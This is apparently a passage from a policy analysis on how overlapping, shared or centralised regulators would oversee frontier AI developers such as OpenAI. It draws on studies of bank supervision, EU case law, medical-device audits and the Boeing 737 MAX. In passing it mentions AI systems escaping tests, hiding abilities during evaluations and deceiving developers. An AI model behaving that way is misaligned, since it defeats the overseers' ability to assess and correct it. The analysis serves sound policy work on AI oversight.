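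The economists then measured the share of each company's annual report that dealt with each topic, and used those shares to calculate the company's average exposure. For example, a company that devotes 60% of its report to a topic with a score of 0.9 and 40% to one with a score of 0.4 has an exposure of 0.7. Across 60,573 company-years, they looked at how each company fared in the following year. They controlled for the amount of regulation on the company's topics and for how many topics its business covered, so the results should reflect how many agencies share the work rather than how many rules there are.

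The sizes below come from the working paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), and may differ somewhat from those in the published article.

| Outcome in the following year | Change when fragmentation is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation, or about $1 million for every $100 million of assets |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
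| Return on assets | Down about 5% of a standard deviation, or one percentage point |
| Sales growth | Down 4.2 percentage points |
| Growth in assets | Down 5.7 percentage points |
| Similar companies listing on the stock market | 0.67 fewer |
| Similar companies moving to another line of business | 8.6% more |

The effects on costs and productivity are small, but those on growth are surprisingly large given that the average company's sales grew by about 11% a year. The growth estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. Sales grew by 12.9% in the fifth of company-years with the least fragmentation and by 9.5% in the fifth with the most, a gap of only 3.4 points even though their fragmentation differs by about three standard deviations. Excluding companies whose assets had changed by more than 20% in a year reduced the estimated effect on sales growth by over 40%, though it remained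 statistically significant.

Small companies also become more likely to leave an industry as fragmentation rises, according to the published article. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over more sales. If the same is true of AI, overlapping regulators could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals even while they burden it. California's SB 53 reduces this risk by reserving its heavier duties for large developers.

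*The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, a later study from CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that companies whose oversight was one standard deviation more fragmented were 21.7% less likely to become takeover targets. It suggests this is because buyers find such companies harder to value.

### Why inconsistent demands matter most

If two agencies ask a factory for the same pollution figures, its staff have to fill in two forms. If one agency wants metric units and the other imperial, the staff also have to convert the factory's records, and if the agencies' limits conflict, the staff may not know which to obey. Kalmenovitz and colleagues concluded that regulatory fragmentation costs companies money mostly through inconsistency and less through repetition.

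They tested this using documents that agencies wrote together, which are unlikely to contradict each other. For companies whose business mostly concerned topics with joint documents, the effect of fragmentation on overhead was about a fifth smaller, the effect on asset growth was a third smaller, and the effect on profitability was nearly halved. The effects on productivity and sales growth did not differ significantly.

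This evidence is indirect. Agencies may write together mainly on subjects where they already agree, and even these companies had to follow some rules that agencies wrote alone. Still, the evidence suggests that regulators can cut costs without giving up any of their powers. Merely redundant rules also raise costs and slow growth, the economists say in a summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation* on Volkova's website.

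The most useful change for OpenAI might therefore be a common definition of a reportable incident. If California counts an AI system's escape from a test only when someone is hurt, while another authority counts any unauthorised access to an outside computer, OpenAI needs two procedures and may have to argue about which applies. With one definition, it could send the same report to both.

The study measures what fragmentation costs companies but not whether the extra agencies prevented frauds, accidents or pollution, so it can't show that fewer agencies would be better overall. Some of the costs to companies may even benefit the public. Companies with more fragmented oversight spent less on lobbying, probably because they had no single agency to concentrate on.

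Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that federal staff were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise. Some overlap may therefore exist because it helped officials' careers rather than because it served the public.

### When two authorities punish the same conduct

Overlapping regulators can also fine a company twice. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, including through regulatory fines severe enough to count as criminal penalties. In March 2022 the EU's highest court explained how the rule applies to companies with several regulators.

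The first case concerned Belgium's postal company, bpost, which had introduced a new discount system in 2010. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in 2011 for discriminating between customers. In 2012 the competition authority took that fine into account and fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its market power through the same discounts. A Brussels court later annulled the postal fine because the discounts weren't discriminatory, and bpost argued that the second case was double jeopardy.

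Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022) ruling, the double jeopardy rule applies only if both cases concern identical facts, meaning the same company and events bound together in time and place. Earlier competition cases also required the two laws to protect the same interest. *bpost* dropped that requirement, so a company can invoke the rule even when one authority is protecting competition and the other is opening up the postal market.

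A second authority can still punish the same conduct under a different law with a different, complementary aim, if three conditions hold:

- clear rules let the company predict that its conduct could lead to two cases, and that the authorities would coordinate
- the authorities did coordinate, and ran their cases close together in time
- the penalties as a whole match the seriousness of the offence

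The two Belgian decisions, issued 17 months apart, appeared close enough in time. The judges also said that a second fine isn't disproportionate just because it is larger than the first. They left the Brussels court to decide whether the authorities had coordinated.

The other case, Nordzucker, involved two countries applying the same competition law. The German authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million over a cartel. Its decision mentioned a telephone call in which Südzucker and its rival Nordzucker discussed the Austrian market, and the Austrian authority wanted to impose its own fine based partly on that call. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), Austria could go ahead unless the German decision had already dealt with the cartel's aims or effects in Austria,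 and merely mentioning the call was not enough to block a second case.

Suppose the Commission fined OpenAI under the DSA for how it handled distressed users' conversations, and the Irish Data Protection Commission then fined it under the GDPR for the same conduct. To defend the second fine, the Irish authority would need to show that the two regulators had coordinated and that the combined fines were fair. The bpost test gives regulators a reason to coordinate, because a court could overturn the fine of one that acts alone. But the Charter protects companies only against repeated punishment within the EU, so it would not stop Britain or Quebec from fining OpenAI as well.

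In May 2018 Rod Rosenstein, then US Deputy Attorney General, announced a Justice Department policy against "piling on" penalties. WilmerHale's *New DOJ Policy to Prevent "Piling-On"* (2018) describes his concern that a company with several regulators could be punished repeatedly, out of proportion to what it had done. The policy tells the department's lawyers to coordinate with one another and with outside authorities, and to consider what the company is paying elsewhere for the same misconduct. Prosecutors gave Airbus this kind of credit for its payments to France.

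The department's Criminal Division has since narrowed the policy in favour of crime victims. Galeotti (2025), in *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties*, tells prosecutors to ask where the other authority's money will go. Suppose a company owes the department a $100 million criminal fine, which would go into a fund for crime victims, and owes a state $60 million for the same conduct. If the state puts the money into its general budget, prosecutors should generally give no credit for the payment, so the company pays $160 million in total instead of $100 million. Prosecutors have more discretion over payments to foreign authorities, and consider factors such as where the harm occurred and who found the evidence.

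A company must ask for credit early, and it can't enforce the guidance in court. The policy also doesn't bind state attorneys general. If several of the eight states suing OpenAI win penalties for the same design choices, each court would have to decide whether to consider the other penalties.

### A burden the court did not accept

A company can also challenge a demand for information as too burdensome, but it has to prove that it is. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X formal demands for data on how they moderate content, including how many users had seen harmful material (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). X called its demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, 2026) and said compliance would cost millions of pounds (InternetUA,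 *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора*, 2026, citing Reuters).

The High Court in London ruled against Meta, X and TikTok on 30 October because they had failed to show that Ofcom's data demands were disproportionately burdensome (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). The case was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to make such demands, according to Hudson's *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (2026). Meta said it was disappointed and still thought that collecting information on this scale was neither necessary nor proportionate.

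A regulator's demand for data can be expensive without duplicating another regulator's. Even a bill of several million pounds would be small for companies of this size, and Ofcom can hardly judge whether users are safe without knowing what those users see. The ruling doesn't settle what would happen if two regulators demanded nearly the same data in different formats. An AI developer challenging such demands would do better to show the court both requests, the fields they share and the cost of preparing each than to complain about its total workload.

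### One audit for five regulators

Regulators can avoid some repeated work through mutual reliance, which means accepting another authority's inspection or approval instead of repeating it. The Medical Device Single Audit Program, one of the most developed examples, began as a pilot in 2014 and has operated fully since 2017. Its members are the medical device regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

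A manufacturer of insulin pumps, for example, hires an auditing company that the five regulators have approved. The auditors check how the manufacturer designs its pumps, buys parts, controls production and handles complaints. They apply ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and the special requirements of each member country where the manufacturer sells. They grade any faults from 1 to 5, and must warn the regulators within five working days if they find the most serious kind. They return every year and do a full reassessment every third year.

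The regulators share the audit report, but each decides what to do about it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of a routine inspection, but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. Canada goes furthest and has required most manufacturers to take part since 2019. None of the five treats the audit as proof that a particular pump is safe enough to sell. Each decides that separately under its own country's law.

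In a hypothetical case, replacing five four-day inspections with one eight-day inspection would save a manufacturer 12 days with inspectors. Reliable public figures on the program's actual savings are scarce. Thousands of sites take part, but this is weak evidence of savings because many must join to sell in Canada. A small company that sells only in Canada gains little from an audit built for five countries.

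The program also has a conflict of interest, because manufacturers choose and pay their auditors. The regulators try to control this by assessing the auditing companies, including watching them at work. An equivalent program for frontier AI would need the same check and a standard as settled as ISO 13485. Auditors could probably agree on whether OpenAI controls access to its models' files, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

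### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about reliance

For decades, aviation authorities have saved a great deal of effort by relying on one another's work. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new aircraft, and other countries then "validate" the certificate, concentrating on new or unusual features instead of repeating the whole review. Air travel became much safer while this system was in use.

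The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and authorities elsewhere largely accepted its work. The aircraft had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings set off the system on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

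The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which brought together its own experts, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of the EU, China, Brazil and Indonesia. The team's October 2019 report criticised both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had changed MCAS during development without fully updating its safety assessments, and had spread information about the system across several documents. Nobody had assessed the system as a whole. The team thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if the agency's specialists had understood it.

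The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and the team found signs that some of them had come under undue pressure. Foreign authorities were therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing's own staff. Many countries had approved the aircraft, but most of their authorities, like regulators who all read the same company report, knew about MCAS only what Boeing had chosen to emphasise.

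The authorities had kept the power to act separately, which proved valuable after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. The EU's aviation agency then refused to let the FAA review Boeing's changes on its behalf and carried out its own test flights. It let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA did.

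The case shows the danger of relying on another authority's conclusion without knowing how much of the work that authority did itself. It doesn't prove that each country should certify every aircraft from the beginning. Smaller authorities lack the engineers, and a second full review might have missed MCAS too if Boeing had described it the same way.

### What regulators can safely share

The joint review also suggests a good way to divide the work. Ten authorities studied the same documents and questioned the same people, but each decided separately when the aircraft could fly again in its own airspace.

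Regulators of a frontier developer could likewise share documents, interview records, incident timelines and test results at little risk to their independence, provided the law allows it. Suppose the EU AI Office tests how well a new OpenAI model can break into computer networks. If it passes the results to a British regulator, it should include the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and the complete logs, because a summary that called the risk "moderate" would hide any weaknesses in the test. The British regulator could then see, for instance, that the model had only ten minutes for each task, and rerun some tasks with more time.

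Each regulator should still judge risk independently. Two regulators may agree that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks but disagree about whether that is acceptable, because one is responsible for a country with poorly protected hospitals. Each should also choose some of its own questions, in case a shared list leaves out a danger.

How far a regulator can rely on another authority's test depends on how well experts understand that test and how serious a mistake would be. A regulator can reasonably accept another authority's check that OpenAI encrypts its backups, because the method is established and a second check would probably give the same answer. Tests for whether a model would deceive its developer are much less reliable, so a second team with different methods is worth paying for even if OpenAI has to answer some questions twice.

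## Do companies choose lenient regulators?

If regulators accept one another's tests, a company has a reason to choose who tests it first. In theory, this choice can push regulators to compete by being lenient. That is a problem in practice only if regulators differ in strictness, companies switch regulators because of those differences, and the switching causes harm. The best evidence comes from American banks, which can choose among regulators and sometimes switch. Calomiris (2009) found no convincing evidence that this choice weakened standards and only slightly more that it improved them, though economists have learned a good deal since then.

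### One bank, two examiners

An American bank gets its charter, or licence, from either a state or the federal government. A state-chartered bank answers to the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners from all these agencies use the same scale to rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, based on capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

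Comparing two regulators' average ratings would not show which is stricter. If risky banks prefer a lenient regulator, the banks it oversees may get bad ratings even though it judges them leniently.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule meant to reduce red tape. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. For example, the FDIC might examine a small Ohio bank in January 2001, the state in July 2002, and the FDIC again in January 2004. The order doesn't depend on the bank's preference or its condition. Across thousands of examinations, federal and state examiners should therefore see banks in about the same condition. Any consistent difference in their ratings must come from the examiners, or from how banks behave when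 they know who is coming.

Federal examiners were clearly stricter. Between 1996 and 2010, they made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades.

| Examiners who took turns | Downgrades made by the federal examiner | Upgrades made by the federal examiner |
|---|---|---|
| State and Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| State and FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the sample | 62% | 45% |

A bank's average rating therefore worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less under federal examiners, but their lending grew at the same rate.

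State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests they worried about hurting the local economy. They were also more lenient where their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state officials went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

The banks in the rotation were mostly small and healthy. Only those rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part, and they averaged less than $200 million in assets in 1996. The results still matter for AI because the examiners differed even though they were applying the same rules and the same five-point scale. Regulators who judge whether a developer has "adequately" reduced a risk have more room to differ.

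### Why banks switch

*Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) found that 10.8% of American banks changed their main federal regulator at least once between 1977 and 2003. Banks made 2,298 changes in all, about a third of them after mergers. Managers usually said they wanted permission for new kinds of business, lower compliance costs or an easier way to expand across the country.

Most bank regulators rely on fees from the banks they oversee, so they had a financial reason to care whether banks left. When JPMorgan Chase switched from a state charter to a national one in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

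Rosen thinks most of this competition was healthy. The study excluded banks that had recently merged and compared the other switchers with similar banks that did not switch. Five years after a switch, a bank's return on assets had risen by about a tenth. Its ratio of equity to assets had fallen by about a twentieth, but broader measures showed no clear rise in risk. An earlier article, *Is Three a Crowd* (Rosen 2003), reported evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and therefore resisted any change that would mean more work.

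*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) gives more reason to suspect that banks choose lenient regulators. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that moved to a state charter. The pattern was similar for banks that moved from a state charter to a national one. Safer banks might find it easier to switch, which could also explain the better ratings. Rezende therefore used differences in regulators' fees to predict which banks would move, since a bank that moves because a state charges less isn't necessarily safer than one that stays.

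With this method, switching cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12–14% to almost zero. A simpler comparison, which controlled for banks' finances but not their reasons for switching, gave a drop of 7 to 9 percentage points. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the statistical model's assumptions, so the smaller figures are probably safer to use.

Rezende found improvement after switches in both directions, which suggests that regulators were generous to newcomers, whichever regulator the bank had left. If banks were only looking for the more lenient regulator, most of the benefit should come from moving towards it.

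Rosen and Rezende disagree about what banks were escaping. Colonial Bank, for example, moved from a national to a state charter in 2008, while its federal regulator was preparing to downgrade it, and failed a year later. If Colonial deserved the downgrade, it was avoiding scrutiny, but a well-run bank with an overly cautious examiner would have moved too. Neither study could observe motives directly. Cost was one motive, since banks moved more often when their own regulator charged more. After the 2008 crisis, small banks moved to state charters partly for better access to officials. A law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed said state regulators are more likely to answer a small bank's phone call.

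### Whether leniency does damage

Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. Individual banks were also 40% more likely to fall to a rating of 4 or 5 later if the gap between their federal and state ratings had been one standard deviation wider. They think lenient ratings made banks slower to fix their problems, but they don't claim to have proved it. A weak local economy could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail, although this explains the results for states better than those for individual banks.

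Failures are also an awkward measure of harm, because a strict regulator closes more banks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis. Banks that happened to get a federal examiner early in the crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. But regulators closed them about a year sooner, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. The drawback was that strictly supervised banks lent less during the crisis.

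The studies of switching have the same problem. Rezende found that banks that had switched in the previous four years had a 0.74% yearly risk of failure, compared with 0.27% for banks with the same ratings that had not switched. This suggests that the switchers' ratings were too generous, but it doesn't show that switching made them fail. Rosen concluded in a 2005 article that the risk of failure did not rise after a switch, but Rezende cites that article as finding more failures among banks that switched after 1991.

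Stricter supervision can increase lending. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) studied savings banks after Congress abolished their lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). They found that the banks came under stricter supervision and then lent about 10% more to small businesses. Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors made the banks fix poor management. Strictness had the opposite effect during the 2008 crisis, perhaps because new capital was much harder to find then.

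### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the best-known example of a regulator that companies supposedly chose for its leniency. It oversaw thrifts, which are savings banks that mainly lend for homes, and it depended on their fees. Three companies under its supervision failed or nearly failed in 2008, but only one had clearly switched regulators to escape scrutiny.

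Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, switched from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007. The OCC had been looking more closely at how Countrywide valued property, and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier kinds of mortgage, according to the official crisis inquiry, which Agarwal and colleagues cite. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Tells OCC It Wants to Become a Thrift* described the attractions of the OTS as a friendlier regulator and less oversight. Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007) reported that the OTS approved the move in March 2007. Ten months later Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The reason for the switch is clearer than how much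 damage it did, because Countrywide had made most of its bad loans under its previous regulators.

AIG was an insurance group that also owned a small savings bank, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) responsible for supervising the whole group. Another part of AIG had sold contracts that protected investors against losses on mortgage securities. When the housing market fell, AIG couldn't pay what it owed on them, and in September 2008 the US government gave it an $85 billion loan. A former OTS director later told the crisis inquiry that he had no idea that month how large these liabilities were. It is not clear that AIG chose the OTS in order to take such risks. The bigger problem was that a small agency with expertise in home loans was supervising one of the world's most complicated financial companies.

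Washington Mutual, a thrift with $300 billion in assets, paid fees that made up 12 to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) budget from 2005 to 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. OTS examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's weak controls, but their superiors did little about it. According to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*, Senate investigators found that the OTS treated the bank as a "constituent" and fought the FDIC over authority when the FDIC, which insured the deposits and was the backup regulator, took a tougher line. The OTS restricted the FDIC's access to the bank's records, and the two agencies disagreed for months in 2008 over how badly to rate the bank.

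Washington Mutual failed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history, and JPMorgan Chase bought it immediately. Without that sale, the failure would have used up the deposit insurance fund, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The agencies' own inspectors general also criticised the FDIC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

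The bank had not needed to switch regulators. A regulator that gets an eighth of its budget from one company may go easy on it just because the company could leave.

The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* objects that the British bank Northern Rock also failed, even though Britain had only one bank supervisor. This is a fair argument against blaming the whole crisis on regulatory competition, but it doesn't explain why the OTS obstructed the FDIC, and competition could still have made the American losses worse. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and divided its work among the other federal regulators.

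### Carmakers and diesel emissions

European carmakers can choose their regulator more directly. Before selling a new model, a carmaker needs "type approval" from a national authority, and one country's approval is valid throughout the EU. The carmaker can apply in any member country, and it pays the laboratory that does the tests.

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. About 8.5 million of the cars were in Europe. Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg had approved cars from the Volkswagen group, and in December 2016 the European Commission began legal action against all four for failing to penalise the company.

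The dispute over Fiat showed how much depended on the approving country. In 2016 German officials suspected that some Fiat models weakened their emission controls after about 22 minutes of driving, slightly longer than the official test, which lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed, and Fiat Chrysler denied cheating. Germany couldn't withdraw an Italian approval, so it asked the European Commission to mediate. In 2017 the Commission opened a case against Italy.

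Neither scandal is good evidence that carmakers looked for a lenient authority. Volkswagen got many of its approvals in Germany and Fiat got its in Italy, and both countries had jobs to protect. Like the American states with high unemployment, Germany and Italy may have been lenient towards companies that had no plans to leave.

Carmakers in the EU can still choose which national authority approves their cars, but a law that took effect in September 2020 made the choice matter less. National authorities must test a sample of cars already on sale, including models that other countries approved. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car. New diesel cars have become much cleaner on the road, but the EU also introduced stricter road tests in 2017, so it is hard to tell how much the change in supervision contributed.

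### The argument about Ireland

Many of the largest American technology companies answer mainly to the Irish Data Protection Commission on privacy. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The commission replied that it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead regulator since 2018.

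Both figures can be right. Most complaints concern one person's problem, such as a company's refusal to delete an account, and the commission can settle them without a formal decision. The campaigners were counting large cases that could change how a company treats everybody. Their figure is more relevant to forum shopping, but it came only three years after the GDPR took effect, when few large investigations anywhere in Europe had finished.

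The commission has since imposed more than €4 billion in fines, far more than any other EU privacy regulator. This is strong evidence that it does act, but weaker evidence that it isn't lenient. The other authorities forced it to impose the largest fine, against Meta. Companies have appealed most of the large fines and have paid very little of the total so far.

Ireland had other attractions, including English-speaking staff, access to the EU market and a corporate tax rate that stayed at 12.5% for two decades. Apple arrived in 1980, Google in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, well before the one-stop shop began in 2018. Privacy regulation could still have played a small part in Facebook's choice, because a company's location already mattered under the older EU law. TikTok's case is more ambiguous because it made Dublin its European base for privacy purposes in 2020, when the advantages of having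 one lead regulator were well known.

Amazon's choice also complicates the critics' argument. Its European headquarters are in Luxembourg, another country with low taxes and a small privacy authority. In 2021 that authority fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR, although Amazon challenged it in court.

Unlike the OTS, the Irish commission gets its budget from the state and wouldn't lose fees if Meta left. But the Irish government would lose a lot of tax revenue, because a few foreign companies pay a large share of the country's corporate tax. It is hard to establish whether this affects the commission's decisions. Nobody has repeated Agarwal and colleagues' study of bank examiners for privacy regulators, because no company alternates between the Irish and German authorities.

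### What frontier developers have done

There is little evidence on frontier developers. There are too few of them for a statistical study like Rezende's, and they choose locations for many reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies, which value the state's specialist business courts. This brought OpenAI extra oversight, because its 2025 restructuring had to satisfy the attorneys general of both Delaware and California, where it operated. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each made an Irish company responsible for their users' data. This could be forum shopping, but tax, staffing or imitation could explain it equally well.

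OpenAI has twice raised the possibility of leaving a jurisdiction. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed moving out of California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans and in October assured California's attorney general that it would stay. This talk may have affected the negotiations, but there is no public evidence that either government conceded anything because of it.

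Late launches are more common. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish commission had complained that it had too little information about the product. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU or Britain until about three months later.

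The companies didn't change regulators in these cases, so the delays aren't forum shopping. They suggest that a developer has little choice of regulator. If it wants European users, it has to deal with European law wherever it is based, so it can only delay a product or withdraw it. Bard's delay also shows that the Irish regulator can hold up a launch.

### Remedies that governments have tried

Rotation prevents a company from settling permanently with its favourite regulator, but lenient regulators can undo some of what strict ones do, as happened with American banks. Federal and state examiners used to oversee the same banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues found that once the examiners began taking turns, these banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. The banks also reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. This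 suggests that supervision had become more lenient, because the stricter examiner now came only every other time.

A second remedy is to let the old regulator veto the move. Since 2010, an American bank under a serious enforcement order generally can't change its charter if its current regulator objects. Federal regulators had agreed in 2009 that a bank should keep its rating when it changes charter. A similar veto in EU privacy law could have let Italy finish its case against OpenAI after the company came under Irish supervision. The veto needs limits, or a regulator could use it to keep a company that has a good reason to move. The American version applies only while a serious problem is unresolved.

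Governments can also let other authorities overrule the one the company chose. The EU's privacy authorities do this by voting on disputed decisions, and the Commission can now order a recall of cars that a national authority approved. This power works best when the other authorities can gather evidence themselves. The FDIC was supposed to be a check on the OTS, but it depended on the OTS for access to Washington Mutual's records.

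The most direct remedy is to base a regulator's power on where a company's users are, as Britain's online safety law does. A developer can then escape a strict regulator only by leaving that regulator's market. Few developers would give up a market as large as the United States or the EU for long. A small country has less leverage, because a developer might decide that serving users there isn't worth the cost of complying.

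## Would one regulator with exclusive powers do better?

A company can't pick a lenient regulator when the law gives it only one. A single regulator would also save OpenAI from answering similar questions several times, and could gather scarce technical staff in one place. But if that regulator missed a danger or failed to act on it, no other regulator could step in.

In the example of two independent regulators who together catch 91% of serious failures, a single replacement would have to catch 91% to protect the public equally well. If the two relied on the same incomplete company report, the replacement would only have to match the 75% they caught together. Merging regulators therefore makes most sense when they duplicate each other's work, or when the merged regulator would be much better at the job than either was alone.

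### The AI Office takes over from national authorities

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to merge part of its AI oversight under the AI Office. The Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The office's exclusive powers took effect on 2 August.

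The European Commission was already the only supervisor of general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes the Commission's AI Office the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against the makers of AI systems that are built on a model from the same company or corporate group, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Without the reference to corporate groups, a developer might have changed its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

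National authorities keep some systems that would otherwise fall into the first group:

- AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI for use in the courts

When the AI Office inspects a company, its officials can enter the premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National authorities must help if the company resists, and can call the police. In some countries the Office first needs a judge's permission. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, that would be about $1.4 million a day, five times the maximum under DORA. But the Office can enter only premises in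 the EU, so it could inspect OpenAI's Dublin office and not its San Francisco headquarters.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines, but the national authority can't then take the case itself. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the Office's staff, and the amendment's commitment to "adequate resources" doesn't include a figure.

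### Who would supervise a hiring tool

Suppose OpenAI sold a tool that ranks job applicants, built it on its own model, and a Polish supermarket chain used it.

| Question | Who would supervise |
|---|---|
| Could the underlying model help someone carry out a cyberattack? | AI Office |
| Does the tool meet the AI Act's standards on accuracy and bias? | AI Office |
| Do the supermarket's managers check the rankings properly? | Poland's AI authority |
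| Can OpenAI use the applicants' CVs to train its models? | Irish Data Protection Commission, as lead |
| Can the supermarket put the CVs into the tool? | Poland's privacy authority |
| Did the supermarket discriminate against women? | Polish courts |

Before the amendment, authorities in several countries might have examined the second question, but much the same supervisors would have handled the other five. If a start-up in Paris built the same tool on OpenAI's model, France's AI authority would supervise the tool while the AI Office supervised the model. The two regulators would have to work out which company had caused any bias.

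For now the AI Office has little to enforce against such a tool, because the amendment also delayed most of the rules for hiring systems until December 2027.

The amendment leaves privacy law intact, though it lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights go through the AI Office to get documents that companies keep under the AI Act. But the Office can use what it collects with its new powers only to enforce the AI Act. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the DSA, but under a recital to the amendment, its officials may use evidence from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore have to give the Commission the same documents twice.

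### When another authority needs to interpret the same law

Even when one authority has exclusive power over a law, others may still have to consider that law in their own cases. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Facebook from combining people's Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites unless they freely agreed. It considered this practice an abuse of market power, partly because the practice broke the GDPR. Facebook, now Meta, objected that privacy was a matter for its lead privacy regulator in Ireland.

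The EU's Court of Justice sided with the German authority on this point in July 2023. Its ruling, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, lets competition authorities consider breaches of privacy law when a competition case requires it, provided they consult the privacy regulator. They must first check whether a privacy regulator or a court has already ruled on the conduct. If a privacy regulator is still investigating, the competition authority may have to wait for its decision, but can carry on if the regulator has no objection.

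The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the Irish authority and two German ones before its decision. None of them was investigating the same facts, and none objected. Consultation probably took little time compared with the lawsuits, since the case did not end until October 2024, when the Bundeskartellamt accepted changes Meta had made.

The ruling rests on EU authorities' general duty to cooperate sincerely, so it may well apply to the AI Act too, though no court has yet confirmed this. If, to decide a privacy case, the Irish authority needed to know whether OpenAI had tested a model properly, it could probably form a view after consulting the AI Office.

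### What changed when the European Central Bank took over

Banking provides the best evidence of what happens when a central authority replaces national ones. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) began to directly supervise the euro area's largest banks, about 120 in all, which held more than four-fifths of its banking assets. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller banks.

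Before the change, the ECB and national supervisors examined the accounts of 130 banks. They cut the banks' asset values by €48 billion and found 25 banks short of capital by a total of €25 billion. This suggests that some national supervisors had been too trusting, although the review also applied stricter common definitions.

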